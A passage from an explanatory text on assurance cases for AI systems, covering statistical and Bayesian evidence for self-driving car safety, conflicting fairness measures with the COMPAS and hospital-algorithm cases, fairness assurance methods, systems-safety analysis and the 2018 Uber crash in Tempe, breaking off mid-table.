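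The agreement on CORONET is encouraging, but 11 inputs are far easier to cover than an image. Dong and colleagues list the remaining difficulties: learning the profile of complex inputs from sparse data, finding correct labels for new inputs, knowing how inputs vary within a cell, detecting rare failures, and choosing a fair sample from an enormous number of cells. They also accept that it is hard to justify assuming the cells' estimates are independent. The method helps find where a model is fragile, but for images its assumptions are too weakly supported for a safety case to rely on its result alone as the failure rate.

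### Starting from prior evidence

The 3/*n* rule does not use what engineers knew before the test. Its 95% confidence means only that a system whose failure rate is above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. Bayesian inference gives a probability that the system meets the limit, by updating a prior belief with the test results. But it normally needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When failures are rare, the choice of prior can determine the answer.

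Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states:

- a confidence *θ* (theta) that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*
- a lowest possible failure rate, since even perfect software cannot prevent a tyre from bursting.

Many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the death rate is below a limit *p* is at least:

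*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set *p* to the human death rate and *ε* to one hundredth of it. They calculate the miles needed for *θ* = 10% and *θ* = 90%, and the same formula gives the other two rows:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
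| 95% | None |

Strong prior evidence can cut the requirement from 275 million miles to 69 million, while weak evidence raises it. In the last row, someone who is already 95% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs no road test to claim that it is at least as safe, but they must justify that prior belief, which is itself a very strong claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on a simple safety monitor, without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Adelard's *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also include this approach and suggest that it could make the amount of testing feasible when prior confidence is fairly high.

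The method requires far more driving once people have died. With 43 deaths, showing a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would take about 79 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. It would take about 6.4 billion under a common Bayesian prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. The method also cannot support a claim of a rate lower than the original goal, however many miles are driven.

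Updating the software also weakens the evidence. Suppose the old version has covered 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, those miles count in full. If the assessor is only 99% confident of that, the new version needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own, and at 80% confidence it needs 170 million.

Caution in one part of such a calculation does not guarantee a cautious result. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A less detailed log might record four failures without their types. They show that an assessor who tries to use such a log conservatively can still reach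 a dangerously optimistic conclusion, so developers should record the type of each failure from the start.

### Simulated miles

A simulator can produce billions of miles quickly and present rare dangers much more often than real roads do. If it makes a hazardous scene 100 times more common than in real traffic, testers can count each failure in that scene as one hundredth of a failure. The resulting failure rate is only as accurate as their estimate of how common the scene is in real traffic.

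Simulation is also sometimes the only way to judge a real event. If a monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, that does not show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts reconstruct what would have happened without braking, including how other drivers might have reacted, but the result depends on how the analysts model those drivers.

Dong and colleagues say developers who use simulation as evidence must justify its fidelity, cover enough scenarios, and validate it with some real-world tests. For a learned component, fidelity requires both realistic images and evidence that the component succeeds and fails on simulated scenes much as it does on matching real ones. The simulated road users also need to behave realistically, since the car's actions affect theirs.

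Even a very accurate simulator can't show how a car performs in situations it omits. Suppose these situations make up one mile in a million of real driving, and the car causes one death per 50 of those miles. They alone would add two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate, and simulating more miles would not reveal the problem.

### Driverless miles on real roads

Fleets now cover distances that looked impractical in 2016. In 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported on 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact* data:

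| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain so large a difference. The 95% upper limit on the crash rate is about 0.03 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate.

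Waymo states that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths and uses a national average for all roads. As supporting evidence, Waymo cites a simulation of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

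The comparison partly accounts for the operational profile, because Waymo adjusts the human crash rates to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. But it covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, so the results do not extend to motorways or winter roads. Quartz (2026) reports a similar concern among analysts that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The totals also combine many software versions, so they are better evidence about the fleet's past safety than about the latest release.

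These miles are a test of the whole service, including the sensors, the maps and the remote staff who help the cars in unusual situations. Another manufacturer could not use them to show that the same detector would be safe in a different car. The miles also accumulate only after the cars are on the road without drivers, so they cannot justify the first release. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether each new version is safe enough, and treats the crash statistics as a later check on that decision.

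## Why is a fairness score not enough, and what would a case for fairness contain?

A low failure rate across all users can hide a much higher rate among some of them. Suppose a clinic's risk predictor misses 5% of seriously ill patients. If a tenth of the seriously ill patients belong to a minority group, the predictor could be missing 14% of them and only 4% of the rest. The overall figure might be acceptable in a safety case, but patients in the minority would have good reason to object. Fairness scores compare a system's results between groups like these. There are many such scores, and a system that is fair by one is often unfair by another.

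### Three definitions that conflict

Suppose the predictor either flags a patient as high risk or does not. Three common definitions of fairness are:

- **Statistical parity:** The predictor flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal false positive rates:** Among healthy patients, it wrongly flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal predictive value:** Among flagged patients, the same share of each group are really ill.

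Each sounds reasonable, but they conflict when the groups have different base rates, as when illness is more common in one group than in the other. The table shows a predictor with the same predictive value and the same miss rate in two groups of 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill patients (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Ill patients flagged | 400 | 160 |
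| Ill patients missed (miss rate) | 100 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| Healthy patients flagged (false positive rate) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill (predictive value) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Share of the group flagged | 50% | 20% |

Flagged patients are equally likely to be ill in both groups, and ill patients have the same chance of being flagged. But a healthy patient in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a healthy patient in group B. The predictor also fails statistical parity.

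Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the identity behind these figures:

false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × (1 − *m*)

Here *p* is the base rate, *v* the predictive value and *m* the miss rate. The predictor correctly flags a share *p*(1 − *m*) of the whole group. With a predictive value of 0.8, one false alarm accompanies every four correct flags, which gives the factor (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* = 0.25. Dividing by 1 − *p* then expresses the false alarms as a share of the healthy patients:

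- **Group A:** (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20
- **Group B:** (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05

If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups and *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the predictor never raises a false alarm. Developers can make the rates equal only by letting *v* or *m* differ between the groups. For example, to bring group A's false positive rate down to 5% while keeping the predictive value at 80%, the predictor would have to flag only 100 of the group's 500 ill patients, which would raise its miss rate there from 20% to 80%.

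The conflict does not depend on where developers set the threshold for a flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the risk scores themselves. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients with a score of 0.3 are ill, whichever group they belong to. Each group's average score then equals its base rate. Let *x* be the average score of healthy patients and *y* the average score of ill ones, and suppose that both are the same in every group. Then for each group:

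*p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *p**y*

Two groups with different values of *p* can both satisfy this equation only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the predictor is never wrong.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these definitions concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whether to release or detain people before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with arrests over the following two years, and treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

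| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Score above 4 | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high score. Northpointe replied that the predictive value was about the same for both groups. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica's analysis, found that COMPAS was well calibrated, so that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants.

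Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right about the numbers. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value (63%) and miss rate (28%) for white defendants as for black ones, the identity would still give white defendants a false positive rate of only 27%, against 45% for black defendants. Most of the gap therefore follows from the different base rates. Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance at a threshold of 7, higher than the ProPublica threshold that some critics thought was too low.

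The identity does not establish whether the tool was fair, because that depends on what happens to people with high scores. For this reason, Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". She considers a simple policy under which everyone rated high risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between black and white defendants is then the maximum penalty minus the minimum, multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high rating added 12 months, then with the gap of 21 percentage points, these black defendants would receive about two and a half months more on average. But if officials used the same ratings to offer help, as the federal courts do with a different tool, a false positive could be a benefit.

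According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a data processing error raised the apparent reoffending rate from the correct figure of 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely changed the false positive and miss rates. If those rates stay the same, correcting it lowers the predictive value for all defendants from 61% to about 52%. A mistake in preparing the data can therefore distort the measure one side prefers while barely affecting the other side's.

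### What a good score can hide

Even if everyone agreed on a definition, developers could satisfy it in ways that help nobody. In the clinic example, they could equalise the false positive rates by flagging another 126 patients from group B at random. About 120 of them would be healthy, so that group's rate would rise from 5% to 20%, and the predictor would pass the test only by giving more people false alarms.

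*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from recruitment. A company whose model discriminates against women could add a rule that selects one woman for every man. That would achieve statistical parity even if the model could not tell which women were suited to the job. Some of the women it chose might then struggle, which could seem to confirm the prejudice the rule was meant to correct.

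Fairness scores also tend to cover only the people the system makes predictions about. In a clinic, a score might compare error rates between groups of patients, but the system also affects staff. Doctors may have to learn to use it in their own time, lose skills by relying on it, or take the blame when it is wrong.

The most serious gap is that a fairness score, like other scores, inherits any error in the target, the outcome that the model learns to predict. ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending, but some people reoffend without being arrested, and police may arrest members of one group more readily than members of another. If they do, the base rates partly reflect unequal treatment.

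Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found a clear case of this in an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost. The researchers compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital. Patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, whatever their race, so testing the scores against cost would have shown little wrong.

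The black patients were much sicker, however. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, and the algorithm treated lower spending as lower need. Selecting patients by illness would have raised the black share of those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that the algorithm had been in use since at least 2013. No adjustment to the fairness score would have fixed this as long as the score relied on cost. The researchers had to question the target itself, which required separate data on health.

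### A fairness case for a diabetes tool

Kaas and colleagues propose making fairness the top claim of an assurance case and supporting it with evidence from every stage of a project. Their method, Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, comes with free software for building the argument. It uses goals, context, strategies and evidence much as GSN does. But Burr and Leslie, whose ethical assurance it builds on, kept the notation simpler so that people without technical training could take part.

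The example is a tool for patients with type 2 diabetes. It predicts whether a patient is at high or low risk of developing hypertension (high blood pressure), for instance by the next check-up in six months, and a clinician decides what to do. The developers selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records from Bradford in northern England. They used the 20 items of information that appeared most often, such as body mass index and blood cell counts, and combined the predictions of four models.

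The top claim has to be more specific than "the tool is fair". Burr and Leslie recommend naming the technology, the setting and the specific goal. Here the claim might be that clinicians who use the tool in Bradford's practices will identify hypertension equally well in all groups of patients, without an unfair burden on the clinicians. The table gives seven claims that could support this one, based on the considerations Kaas and colleagues list for each stage.

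| Subject | Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | Predicting hypertension is a suitable way to help these patients. | Comparison with alternatives, such as more frequent blood pressure checks |
| Participation | Patients and clinicians influenced the design. | Meeting records that show what the team changed as a result |
| Data | The records represent the patients whom the tool will serve. | Comparison of the selected records with the local population, and tests of how the team filled gaps |
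| Metric choice | The team chose a suitable fairness measure, and the tool meets it. | Written reasons for the choice, and **the fairness score** for each group |
| Explanation | Clinicians can understand why the tool gave a result. | Trials in which clinicians use the explanations on realistic cases |
| Clinicians' use | Clinicians have the training, time and authority to use the tool well. | Training records, workload studies and a policy on disagreeing with the tool |
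| Monitoring | A qualified person will notice unfair results and can change or withdraw the tool. | A named person, limits that trigger action, and regular results by group |

The fairness score appears in only one row, where it supports only half of the claim. The other half needs a warrant, a term Burr and Leslie take from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin for the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim. Showing that the tool has equal miss rates in all groups does not explain why misses matter more than false alarms. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that in medical diagnosis a miss may be by far the most harmful error, because the patient goes without treatment. A false alarm about hypertension might lead only to another blood pressure reading. If it led straight to medication, the team would have to weigh the two errors again.

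The score must also be based on enough data from each group. If the tool misses 10 of the 50 patients in one ethnic group who later develop hypertension, the true miss rate for that group could plausibly be from 10% to 34%, so a finding of "no significant difference" from other groups would be weak evidence that the miss rates are similar.

Kaas and colleagues do not present a completed case, and the project they describe would leave several of the claims unsupported. The developers measured accuracy and Cohen's kappa, which is accuracy adjusted for chance agreement, because these were the defaults in their software. Neither measure compares groups of patients, and Kaas and colleagues report no fairness score. The developers also chose the four types of model because other diabetes researchers commonly used them. Kaas and colleagues want the assurance case to justify such choices, though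 they see nothing inherently unfair in popular models and default measures.

The data claim would be harder to support. The developers used fewer than one in ten of the available records. If complete records come mostly from people who visit their doctor often, the selection may under-represent people who struggle to get an appointment. Where a value was missing, the developers substituted the average from other patients. Suppose the average body mass index is 31 among patients with a recorded value, but 27 in a group whose records are often incomplete. Many members of that group would then enter the training data as heavier than they are, which could distort their predicted risk.

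The target variable raises a similar difficulty. *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, includes a sample claim that target variables or their proxies "do not reflect underlying structural biases or discrimination". A hypertension model learns from recorded diagnoses, and people with poor access to care may have the condition without a diagnosis. Burr and Leslie call this diagnostic access bias. Their hypothetical team asks clinicians and social care workers who know the area to assess how likely this bias is. For the diabetes tool, measuring the blood pressure of a random sample of patients, including some who rarely attend, would be a stronger check.

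The developers consulted a clinician several times to check that the chosen information matched what clinicians use to judge the risk. This is useful evidence for the data claim, but one clinician cannot speak for the patients. Kaas and colleagues think patients should be involved from the planning stage. Patients might object, for example, to a tool that reduces complex facts about their bodies to a single measure such as body mass index.

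Some claims about clinicians depend on decisions that no developer can make alone. Kaas and colleagues ask whether a clinician should treat the prediction like the opinion of a junior colleague or a senior one, and what happens to a clinician who overrules the tool and turns out to be wrong. Monitoring also depends on such decisions. A hospital might expect clinicians to monitor the tool because they see its results every day, but they may not have the time, and each sees too few patients to notice a gradual decline in its performance for one group. The case would have to include an argument that the arrangement would work and is fair to the clinicians.

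### Choosing and collecting the evidence

A case with seven such claims needs a lot of evidence, and much of it goes out of date whenever the model changes. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) divides the work into two stages. People from different disciplines and affected groups first agree on the goals and claims. Software then gathers evidence for those claims throughout the project. Deciding on the claims first makes it harder for a team to run many tests and then build the argument around the favorable results.

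Sabuncuoglu and colleagues use "justified evidence" to mean documented information that others can verify, based on measurable and reproducible results. Much of it can come from documents that developers already write. A data card describes where a dataset came from and whom it represents, a model card gives a model's intended use and test results, and a use case card describes who will use the system and for what. Because these documents often leave out details about fairness, the researchers add a log that records the groups, measures, results and acceptable limits for each experiment.

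They try this out on FinBERT, a language model that classifies financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Investors can use such classifications to help decide where to invest, so a model that classifies news from rich countries more accurately could divert investment from poorer ones. One claim in their example is that the model gives fair and accurate results across regions. They tested this claim on Indian financial news, with 8,987 items in each class.

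The evidence was mixed:

- **Data:** The dataset's documentation did not explain how its creators had collected the news or whom it represented. A separate program found words linked to an organisation or country in 5,622 items, about a fifth of the total.
- **Accuracy:** FinBERT classified 57% of the Indian items correctly, compared with a reported 88% on its original test data. Guessing would give 33%.
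- **Fairness measures:** Sabuncuoglu and colleagues found no significant difference between groups on statistical parity or on two measures based on error rates.
- **A single example:** FinBERT was completely confident that a report of a 97% fall in car registrations was positive. Replacing "Europe" with "Asia" or "Africa" did not change the result, but removing a sentence about 1.68 million new cars made it negative.

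Sabuncuoglu and colleagues conclude that the car example points to a problem with reliability, not fairness. That seems right for this example, but the fall in accuracy bears directly on their claim about regions. If FinBERT is 31 percentage points less accurate on Indian news, anyone who relies on it to judge Indian companies gets much worse service, regardless of its scores on the fairness measures.

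The comparison does not establish that either, because the two datasets may differ in style, difficulty and labelling. The team would need news from richer countries, labelled by the same people under the same rules. Until then, the case should list the claim about regions as unsupported. Writing the claims first helps here because a reader can see that the fairness measures alone do not support this one.

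### Requirements from the people affected

A project team writing a fairness case may not think of the claims that matter most to other people. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) derives the claims from what users want from a system, and combines these user requirements with evidence and validation by ethics experts or regulators. It adapts System Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method from safety engineering, to turn general wishes into something testable.

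Zhou and Chen work through this process for transparency but not for fairness. The table shows one of their chains next to a fairness chain that a team could build the same way for the diabetes tool.

| Step | Transparency (Zhou and Chen) | Fairness (diabetes tool) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Users cannot get an understandable explanation of a result. | Patients in one group get treatment for hypertension later than others. |
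| Hazard | Explanations are wrong. | The tool gives lower scores to equally ill patients in that group. |
| Possible cause | The system uses an unsuitable explanation method. | Average values replace missing measurements. |
| Constraint | The system must not give a wrong explanation. | Missing data must not lower a group's scores. |
| Requirement | The system displays how faithful its explanations are to the model. | The miss rate for patients with incomplete records stays within an agreed limit. |
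| Check | Evaluation by an algorithm | Test on patients whose full measurements are known |

The fairness chain ends in a score, but the team chose that score because it relates to a specific way patients could be harmed. The same chain could have exposed the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found if somebody had listed "sicker patients miss out on extra care" as a loss and looked for its causes.

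Zhou and Chen apply their platform to a system that shortlists job applicants. The system's requirements include freedom from gender bias and openness about how it reaches decisions. The supplier answers a list of questions and provides evidence, some of it from algorithms that test the data and the model for fairness. A validator accepts each answer or sends it back with comments, and a regulator then checks the result. Zhou and Chen report no measurements from this procedure, so readers cannot tell whether the shortlisting became fairer.

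Zhou and Chen also leave a gap in whom they consult. They list seven groups with an interest in a system, including suppliers, regulators and "AI users", defined as people who rely on AI to inform their decisions. In recruitment, these users are the employer's staff. Job applicants have the most to lose from an unfair shortlist, but they have no group of their own. They could count only as members of the general public, whom Zhou and Chen leave out of their analysis of who depends on whom. A fairness case based on these requirements could therefore satisfy every user and still leave out the people the system assesses.

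### Does the approach work?

A critic could object that much of this evidence shows effort, not results. Minutes of a meeting with patients prove that it took place, but the tool may still miss more cases in one group than another. Kaas and colleagues reply that the evidence should suit the claim. Meeting records can support a claim about who took part in the design, but a claim about error rates needs measurements. Burr and Leslie similarly write that consulting experts about bias may be necessary for a convincing case but is not sufficient.

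Fairness also depends partly on process. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that an employer could give everyone an equal chance by choosing staff by lottery, but most people would find this unfair because it ignores merit. So a case needs evidence about both the process and the results. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim (2026) finds that few existing resources for evaluating AI cover both. The objection therefore applies to the diabetes example as it stands, which describes a process in detail but includes no results by group.

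Measuring a system's results does not support a claim of fairness if the measurement is of something else. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) builds a case for a system that evaluates bids for contracts, in which one human and one AI reviewer replace two human reviewers. It argues that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one, partly because reviewers were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases under the new process and 3.0% under the old. But two reviewers who both undervalue bids from small firms could still be consistent. To support the claim of fairness, the case would need to compare how the two processes treat different kinds of bidder.

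A deeper objection is that an assurance case cannot settle which notion of fairness is right. If ProPublica and Northpointe had each written an assurance case, both could have used accurate figures and sound calculations and still reached opposite conclusions. Burr and Leslie accept that any assurance argument remains open to challenge, and consider this an advantage. The case makes a team state its choice and its reasons, so others can dispute them. Kaas and colleagues complain that Northpointe has never publicly explained why it prefers some measures to others.

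Reasons can also narrow the choice of fairness measure. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of insurance, whose purpose determines which measure to use. Where a society wants everyone to share the risks of ill health, fair premiums are the same for all. With car insurance, people usually expect only drivers with similar risks to share the cost, so a fair premium can be higher for a riskier driver.

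This works only if people agree on the purpose. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's argument about bank loans relies on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. They took the argument from an earlier paper, which they acknowledge does not defend this starting point but appeals to Rawls's influence. Burr and Leslie would have a representative group of experts and affected people choose the measure. That makes the choice more legitimate, but a different group might choose another measure, and somebody still has to decide who counts as representative.

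Open argument also depends on who can read the case. Burr and Leslie recognise that a company could use an ethical assurance case to make a bad project look respectable. They reply that a structured argument makes gaps easier to find and helps people hold the company to account. This is plausible for a published case, but much less so for one the company keeps private. For sensitive evidence, they suggest independent auditors and versions of the case with different levels of detail.

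Finally, there is little evidence that fairness cases make systems fairer. Burr and Leslie say the evidence for the benefits of assurance cases in general is inconclusive. Kaas and colleagues describe their list of considerations as a proof of concept, and Sabuncuoglu and colleagues work through an example but do not deploy a system. Kim reports early signs that a different method, based on interviews and ratings of an organisation's practices, is usable and finds real problems. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance to a real project, a detailed computer model of UK airspace, but the claims are about accuracy and fidelity, not fairness.

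Safety cases are hard to evaluate partly because the accidents they aim to prevent are rare. This is less of a problem for fairness, because a clinic or an employer makes many decisions every week and can compare the results between groups within months. Researchers could ask some hospitals to prepare a fairness case before introducing a tool such as the hypertension predictor, and others to report only a fairness score. They could then compare how long patients in each group waited for treatment.

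## What must the case say about people and organisations?

A patient can be harmed even when the clinic's risk predictor fully meets its specification, because any harm from the predictor depends on how staff use its scores. Safety engineers treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its staff, procedures and management. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, based an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) on this view. It describes a system as a hierarchy in which people and machines control one another through actions and feedback. In this model, an accident happens when this control fails to keep the system out of a hazardous state, which can occur even if no part has broken.

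### A correct warning that comes too late

STAMP is the basis of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Zhou and Chen adapted for *E-LENS*. STPA has four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive.
3. For each control action, ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, to take it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
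4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, and set requirements to prevent it.

Suppose the clinic uses its predictor to find patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hazard is a patient with sepsis whom nobody is treating, and the control action is a doctor's order to start treatment. To see how that order could come too late, an analyst follows the information from the patient to the doctor:

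| Step | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory reports the blood results. | 2 hours | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| The predictor updates its scores. | 1 hour | 55 minutes |
| The ward's screen shows the new scores. | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| A nurse reads the screen and calls a doctor. | 2 hours | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| The doctor sees the patient and orders treatment. | 1 hour | 55 minutes |

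Every step stays within its limit and the warning is correct, but the patient waits almost six hours. This would count as a success in a test of the predictor. A more accurate predictor would not shorten the wait, but sending the alert straight to the doctor would cut it by more than two hours.

Delays in responding to alerts probably matter. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) describes a study of a sepsis alert system that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. The hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Some of that difference may come from which alerts they answered, since a ward too busy to respond may also give worse care in other ways.

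Direct alerts can create another hazard, because doctors who get used to ignoring false alarms may also ignore a correct alert. The same review reports that a widely used sepsis model from the company Epic found only 33% of cases in an independent test, and that only 12% of its alerts were right, or about seven false alarms for every correct alert.

### Lessons from earlier disasters

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI. The title recalls Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which criticised the car industry for blaming crashes on reckless drivers and ignoring the design of its cars. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat scores for accuracy, fairness or robustness as evidence of safety. Such scores describe only the component, not how it interacts with people, incentives and other equipment.

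The paper draws six lessons from past disasters. The last column of the table suggests how a clinic could turn each into a claim a reviewer can check.

| Lesson | Example | Possible claim for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk. | Operators and regulators discounted incidents with the Therac-25 radiation machine, which killed several patients. | Staff investigate every report of a missed patient. |
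| Incentives favour growth and speed. | Boeing held back safety work on the 737 MAX under business pressure. | The people who approve a release gain nothing from an early one. |
| Constant rush uses up safety margins. | Chernobyl's operators ran a delayed test at night because factories had needed the power to meet their quotas. | The schedule leaves time to fix and repeat a failed test. |
| Staff hide or reject bad news. | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model's assumptions after a stress test exposed a weakness. | Failed tests stay on record, and somebody outside the project reviews them. |
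| Safe components do not make a safe system. | Air France 447 crashed although its autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that certification covered. | Trials cover the whole path from blood sample to treatment. |
| Designers leave hard decisions to operators, who then take the blame. | Uber's test car in Tempe relied on its operator in an emergency. | Staff have the time and authority to act on a warning. |

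The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. A few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching below the rockets' design temperatures, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the underlying process the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation comes to accept a warning sign because it has not yet led to disaster. A team could come to accept a sign detector's failures in fog in the same way. Kroll and colleagues conclude that objections need protected channels and a real effect on decisions, not just permission.

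The 737 MAX illustrates a problem that learned components often have, which is that evidence from one system may not apply to another. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's good record in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence for the airliner. But the subsystem differed in important ways there, and Boeing did not explain the differences to pilots. Two crashes killed 346 people. A developer makes the same kind of argument when it offers one vehicle's test results as evidence for another.

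These case histories support some of the paper's conclusions better than others. A single accident in which the parts worked as intended is enough to refute the idea that safe components always make a safe system. But most of the cases are in the paper because something went wrong, so they can't show how much rushing work and disliking bad news raise the risk. Measuring that would require also counting the many organisations that have these faults but have never had a disaster. Investigators also know the outcome when they judge which warnings mattered. The lessons are a good guide to what a reviewer should look for, but they do not show that a particular remedy works.

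Kroll and colleagues are cautious about remedies. They like the idea of appointing a critic to challenge a safety case, but report that experiments with an assigned devil's advocate found little effect when the dissent was not genuine. The "error budget" that some technology companies set for their online services is more promising. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept, and launches stop once a service exceeds that amount. Managers can often override the rule, but must explain why in writing. A clinic could similarly agree on the miss rate at which it will switch the predictor off.

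### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and video:

| Seconds before impact | The software's conclusion | The car and its operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car is travelling at 44 mph, and the operator is looking down. |
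| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either still or moving along the next lane | No change |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, at first still and then moving along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The car plans to steer around it. |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | The software holds back emergency braking. The operator looks up a moment later. |
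| 0.2 | No change | An alarm sounds, and the car plans to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | No change | The operator starts to steer away. The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

The software detected Herzberg in good time but never identified that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them, and its cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

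The braking design relied on the operator. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited one second before any emergency braking. This gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when the wait began. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. The software also did not brake hard to reduce the impact if the braking that Uber permitted could no longer prevent a collision.

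Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

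The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one a few months earlier. A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the video, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage. The company had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

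The car reported no sensor or system failure on the trip, and it held back the brakes just as Uber intended. A safety case would have had to defend at least these claims:

| Claim | Evidence against it before the crash |
|---|---|
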